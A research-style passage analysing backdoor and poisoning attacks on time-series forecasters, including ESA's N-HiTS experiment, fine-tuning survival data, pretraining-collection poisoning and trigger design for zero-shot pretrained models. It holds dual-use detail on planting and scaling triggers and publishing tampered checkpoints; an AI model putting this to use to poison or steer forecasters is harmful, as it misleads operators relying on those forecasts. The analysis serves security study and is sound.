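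The model is N-HiTS, a forecaster with 12.7 million parameters that is a candidate for operational use at ESA. It reads 400 steps of three telemetry channels and forecasts the next 400, or nearly three days at ten-minute intervals. Each trigger lasts 75 steps and appears in one or more channels. Here the target pattern is the trigger itself, which the poisoned model repeats in its forecast:

$$f_p(X)\approx f_c(X),\qquad f_p(X+T)\approx f_c(X)+T$$

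Here $f_c$ is the clean model, $f_p$ is the poisoned copy, $X$ is a clean input and $T$ is the trigger. An attacker who knew what the telemetry looks like during a particular manoeuvre could make the model predict that the manoeuvre will continue. Kotowski and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, a spacecraft could repeatedly enter its protective safe mode.

To plant each trigger, they took the last tenth of the data and divided it into three equal parts. They left one part clean and added a copy of the trigger every 400 steps to the other two. They then fine-tuned all the model's weights on the clean part and one poisoned part, keeping the other poisoned part for validation and testing. The poisoned part used for fine-tuning holds about 61 copies of the trigger. It is a thirtieth of the whole dataset but half of the fine-tuning data, so the result doesn't show that poisoning a thirtieth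 of the fine-tuning data is enough to plant a backdoor.

The spacing makes the association easy to learn. If the copies start exactly 400 steps apart, any 400-step input from the poisoned part contains one copy, whole or in two pieces, and the next 400 steps contain another copy at the same position. BackTime's poisoned data, by contrast, includes many windows where the pattern appears without a complete trigger before it. The ESA triggers are also large, comparable to the range of the signal.

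Kotowski and colleagues plot an example in which the poisoned model reacts to the trigger and the clean model does not. BackTime's main results lack this comparison with a clean model. The comparison matters more when the target pattern is a copy of the trigger, because any model that has learned to continue cycles might repeat a shape from its input.

The experiment differs considerably from a backdoor attack on a general pretrained forecaster such as TimesFM. Each poisoned N-HiTS model forecasts the same three channels it was trained on, and nobody fine-tunes it again before use. An auditor also has a clean earlier version to compare it with. A user who downloads a general forecaster for the first time may have no such clean version, and can't use TimeGuard because training is already over.

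#### Whether a backdoor survives further training

A backdoor in a checkpoint stays intact when a user forecasts zero-shot, because the weights never change, but fine-tuning might weaken or remove it. BackTransfer is the main evidence that a backdoor in a pretrained time-series model can survive fine-tuning, though it attacks classifiers. According to Xiang and colleagues, it plants a backdoor in a pretrained classifier by adding triangular waves to training series and changing their labels, and the backdoor then carries over to later tasks.

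Users of a pretrained classifier often replace its final layer to fit new labels, so a backdoor that survives this change probably affects the features computed by earlier layers. A backdoor might survive more easily in a forecaster, because the output is still a series of future values and the user may be able to keep the final layer. But the attacker wants the forecast to follow an exact shape rather than match one of a few labels, and even a small change in the weights could distort that shape. Both points are inferences, and BackTransfer can't show which matters more.

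For forecasting models, the best available substitute is the test in which Nguyen and colleagues repaired poisoned models by fine-tuning them on clean data. Their results for a fixed random trigger are more relevant than those for BackTime, because someone who poisons a checkpoint can't tune triggers to an unknown user's series.

| Dataset | Model | Attack error before fine-tuning | Attack error after | Increase |
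|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | FEDformer | 14.96 | 48.55 | 225% |
| | SimpleTM | 19.01 | 23.90 | 26% |
| | TimesNet | 19.35 | 20.28 | 5% |
| Weather | FEDformer | 13.40 | 77.68 | 480% |
| | SimpleTM | 18.89 | 23.02 | 22% |
| | TimesNet | 12.68 | 22.35 | 76% |
| ETTm1 | FEDformer | 1.22 | 2.27 | 87% |
| | SimpleTM | 0.97 | 2.08 | 115% |
| | TimesNet | 0.99 | 1.34 | 35% |

On PEMS03, fine-tuning removes the backdoor from FEDformer but barely weakens it in TimesNet. Whether a backdoor survives may therefore depend as much on the pretrained forecaster's architecture as on the amount of fine-tuning. However, these models are small, and Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned each one on the same dataset used to implant its backdoor. A user of a general forecaster would fine-tune it on different series, which might weaken the backdoor less.

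An attacker who publishes a checkpoint also runs the training, as BadTime's attacker does, and so can give the false part of each forecast extra weight, which an attacker who only supplies data cannot do. Fine-tuning removed BadTime's backdoor almost entirely, but only when it used half the training data. Many people choose a general forecaster because they have little data of their own, so few could fine-tune on that much.

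An attacker may not need the original training data. Xiang and colleagues describe TrojanTime, another attack on classifiers, which plants a backdoor by training on synthetic data. If the same approach worked on forecasters, an attacker could download a clean checkpoint, add a backdoor and publish the result as an improved version.

### Poisoning the pretraining collection

An attacker can poison the pretraining collection without access to the developer's systems. They could publish a dataset and wait for a developer to include it, or alter a copy of an existing one. Liu and colleagues assume a similar route for TDBA, in which victims train on public or purchased data.

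Planting a backdoor by poisoning one pretraining dataset is difficult because the other datasets dilute the false readings. PEMS03 has about 9.4 million readings, and BackTime falsifies up to a tenth of them at its default rates. Those false readings would make up less than 0.01% of a hypothetical collection of ten billion. BadTime still works when only 1% of the training windows are poisoned, but its attacker can give those windows more weight in training, which someone who supplies one dataset among many can't do.

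The false share may make the attack look harder than it is. The theorem by Nguyen and colleagues limits how far a triggered forecast can be from the attacker's target, using an approximation of the forecaster. The part of the limit that depends on the clean data is proportional to

$$\frac{N_{bg}\,e^{-\gamma d^2}}{N_p}$$

where $N_{bg}$ and $N_p$ are the numbers of clean and poisoned windows, $d$ is the distance from the triggered input to the most similar clean window, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose the collection grows a thousandfold while the number of poisoned windows stays the same. The attacker can keep this term constant by raising $d^2$ by $\ln(1000)/\gamma$, or about $6.9/\gamma$. So a somewhat more distinctive trigger could in principle make up for an enormous amount of clean data.

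This inference has two weaknesses. A large forecaster may not behave like the approximation, which averages the futures of similar training windows. A collection from many fields also contains many shapes, so a short trigger that resembles none of them could be hard to find and could stand out in the live readings of a particular road or meter. Pretraining only on synthetic series would prevent this attack, unless the attacker could change the program that generates the series.

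Language-model forecasters use a model pretrained on text. To plant a backdoor during pretraining, an attacker would have to write text that makes the model respond to a pattern in numbers, which reaches the model through conversion layers that the user has yet to train. An attacker who tampers with the language model's checkpoint faces the same problem. The user's own training series are a much more likely entry point.

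### Triggers for series the attacker has never seen

Nobody has measured how a trigger would behave in a zero-shot forecaster, so the claims below are inferences from how these models commonly process their input.

Many forecasters first rescale each input window using its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reverse the rescaling at the end:

$$\tilde x=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \hat y=\mu+\sigma f(\tilde x)$$

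This makes a trigger with fixed values unreliable. Raising a reading by 1 kW moves it by half a standard deviation if the meter's standard deviation is 2 kW, but by only a fiftieth if the standard deviation is 50 kW. The attacker would have to scale the trigger to the series, which is possible if they can see recent readings.

Rescaling also helps the attacker, because the model reverses it on the false forecast. A false peak two standard deviations high becomes 4 kW on the first meter and 100 kW on the second, so one backdoor could produce a plausible peak on both. The attacker would have less control over the forecast's absolute level, and so over whether it crosses, for example, the 100 MW limit at which an operator starts another power station.

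Many models also cut the input into patches, short stretches treated as single units. A four-step trigger in a 32-step patch shares the patch with 28 genuine readings, so the model has to recognise it in varied surroundings. The trigger can start at 32 positions relative to the patch boundaries, and at three of them a boundary splits it. With 16-step patches, a 14-step fragment like BadTime's would be split at 13 of 16 positions. An attacker could train the backdoor with the trigger at every position, or always insert it at the end of the input if the boundaries are fixed relative to that end. Patching alone doesn't prevent a backdoor, since PatchTST, the main victim model in *Mind the Intention*, uses patches.

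BackTime builds a graph from the history of its target variables, and BadTime selects particular variables and lags, but someone who poisons a general forecaster for zero-shot use knows none of these. They would probably need one trigger shape that works within a single series, whatever its units and sampling interval. If the model forecasts each variable separately, the trigger must also be in the series whose forecast the attacker wants to change.

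A pattern defined relative to the ordinary forecast, like the one in the ESA models, would suit a pretrained model better than a set of absolute values. But a trigger that works on any series might appear in some of them by chance, because the model would process far more series than BackTime's victim model does. The resulting false forecasts could lead a user to discover the backdoor.

### Test-time attacks on pretrained forecasters

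*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* shows that an attacker can steer general pretrained forecasters without a backdoor, by computing small changes to each input. The study tested unmodified versions of TimesFM, Time-MoE, Moirai, Chronos, UniTS and TabPFN-TS on eight datasets.

The attacker starts from the model's ordinary forecast $\hat x_\tau$ for each future step $\tau$ and defines a false one:

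$$y_\tau=a\,\hat x_\tau+c(\tau)$$

Changing $a$ enlarges, shrinks or flips the forecast, and $c(\tau)$ adds a steady drift or shifts selected steps. For example, with $a=1$ and $c(\tau)=5\tau$, a forecast of 100, 100 and 100 becomes 105, 110 and 115. The attacker may change only a set fraction of the input's readings. By default, these are the most recent ones, because the study found that the models are more sensitive to changes in readings near the start of the forecast. A backdoor trigger would probably work best there too.

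The study reports that minimal changes could reverse a trend, shift a forecast in time or change its amplitude. The size of a "minimal" change may differ between series, because the limit on each change is proportional to the variance of the input. Measured in standard deviations, the limit is 200 times looser for a series with a standard deviation of 100 than for one with 0.5, unless the code standardises the series first. The study also suggests that sparse architectures and pretraining on several tasks may make models more robust.

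Published weights make these attacks easier, because anyone who downloads them can compute exactly how the forecast responds to each reading. Without the weights, the attacker has to query the model. An attacker who can change 50 readings needs at least 51 queries to estimate the effect of each one separately, and may have to repeat this many times for every new input, whereas a fixed backdoor trigger would need no queries.

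Because unmodified models are easy to steer, researchers who claim in future to have planted a backdoor in a pretrained model would also need to test the same trigger on the original checkpoint as a control.
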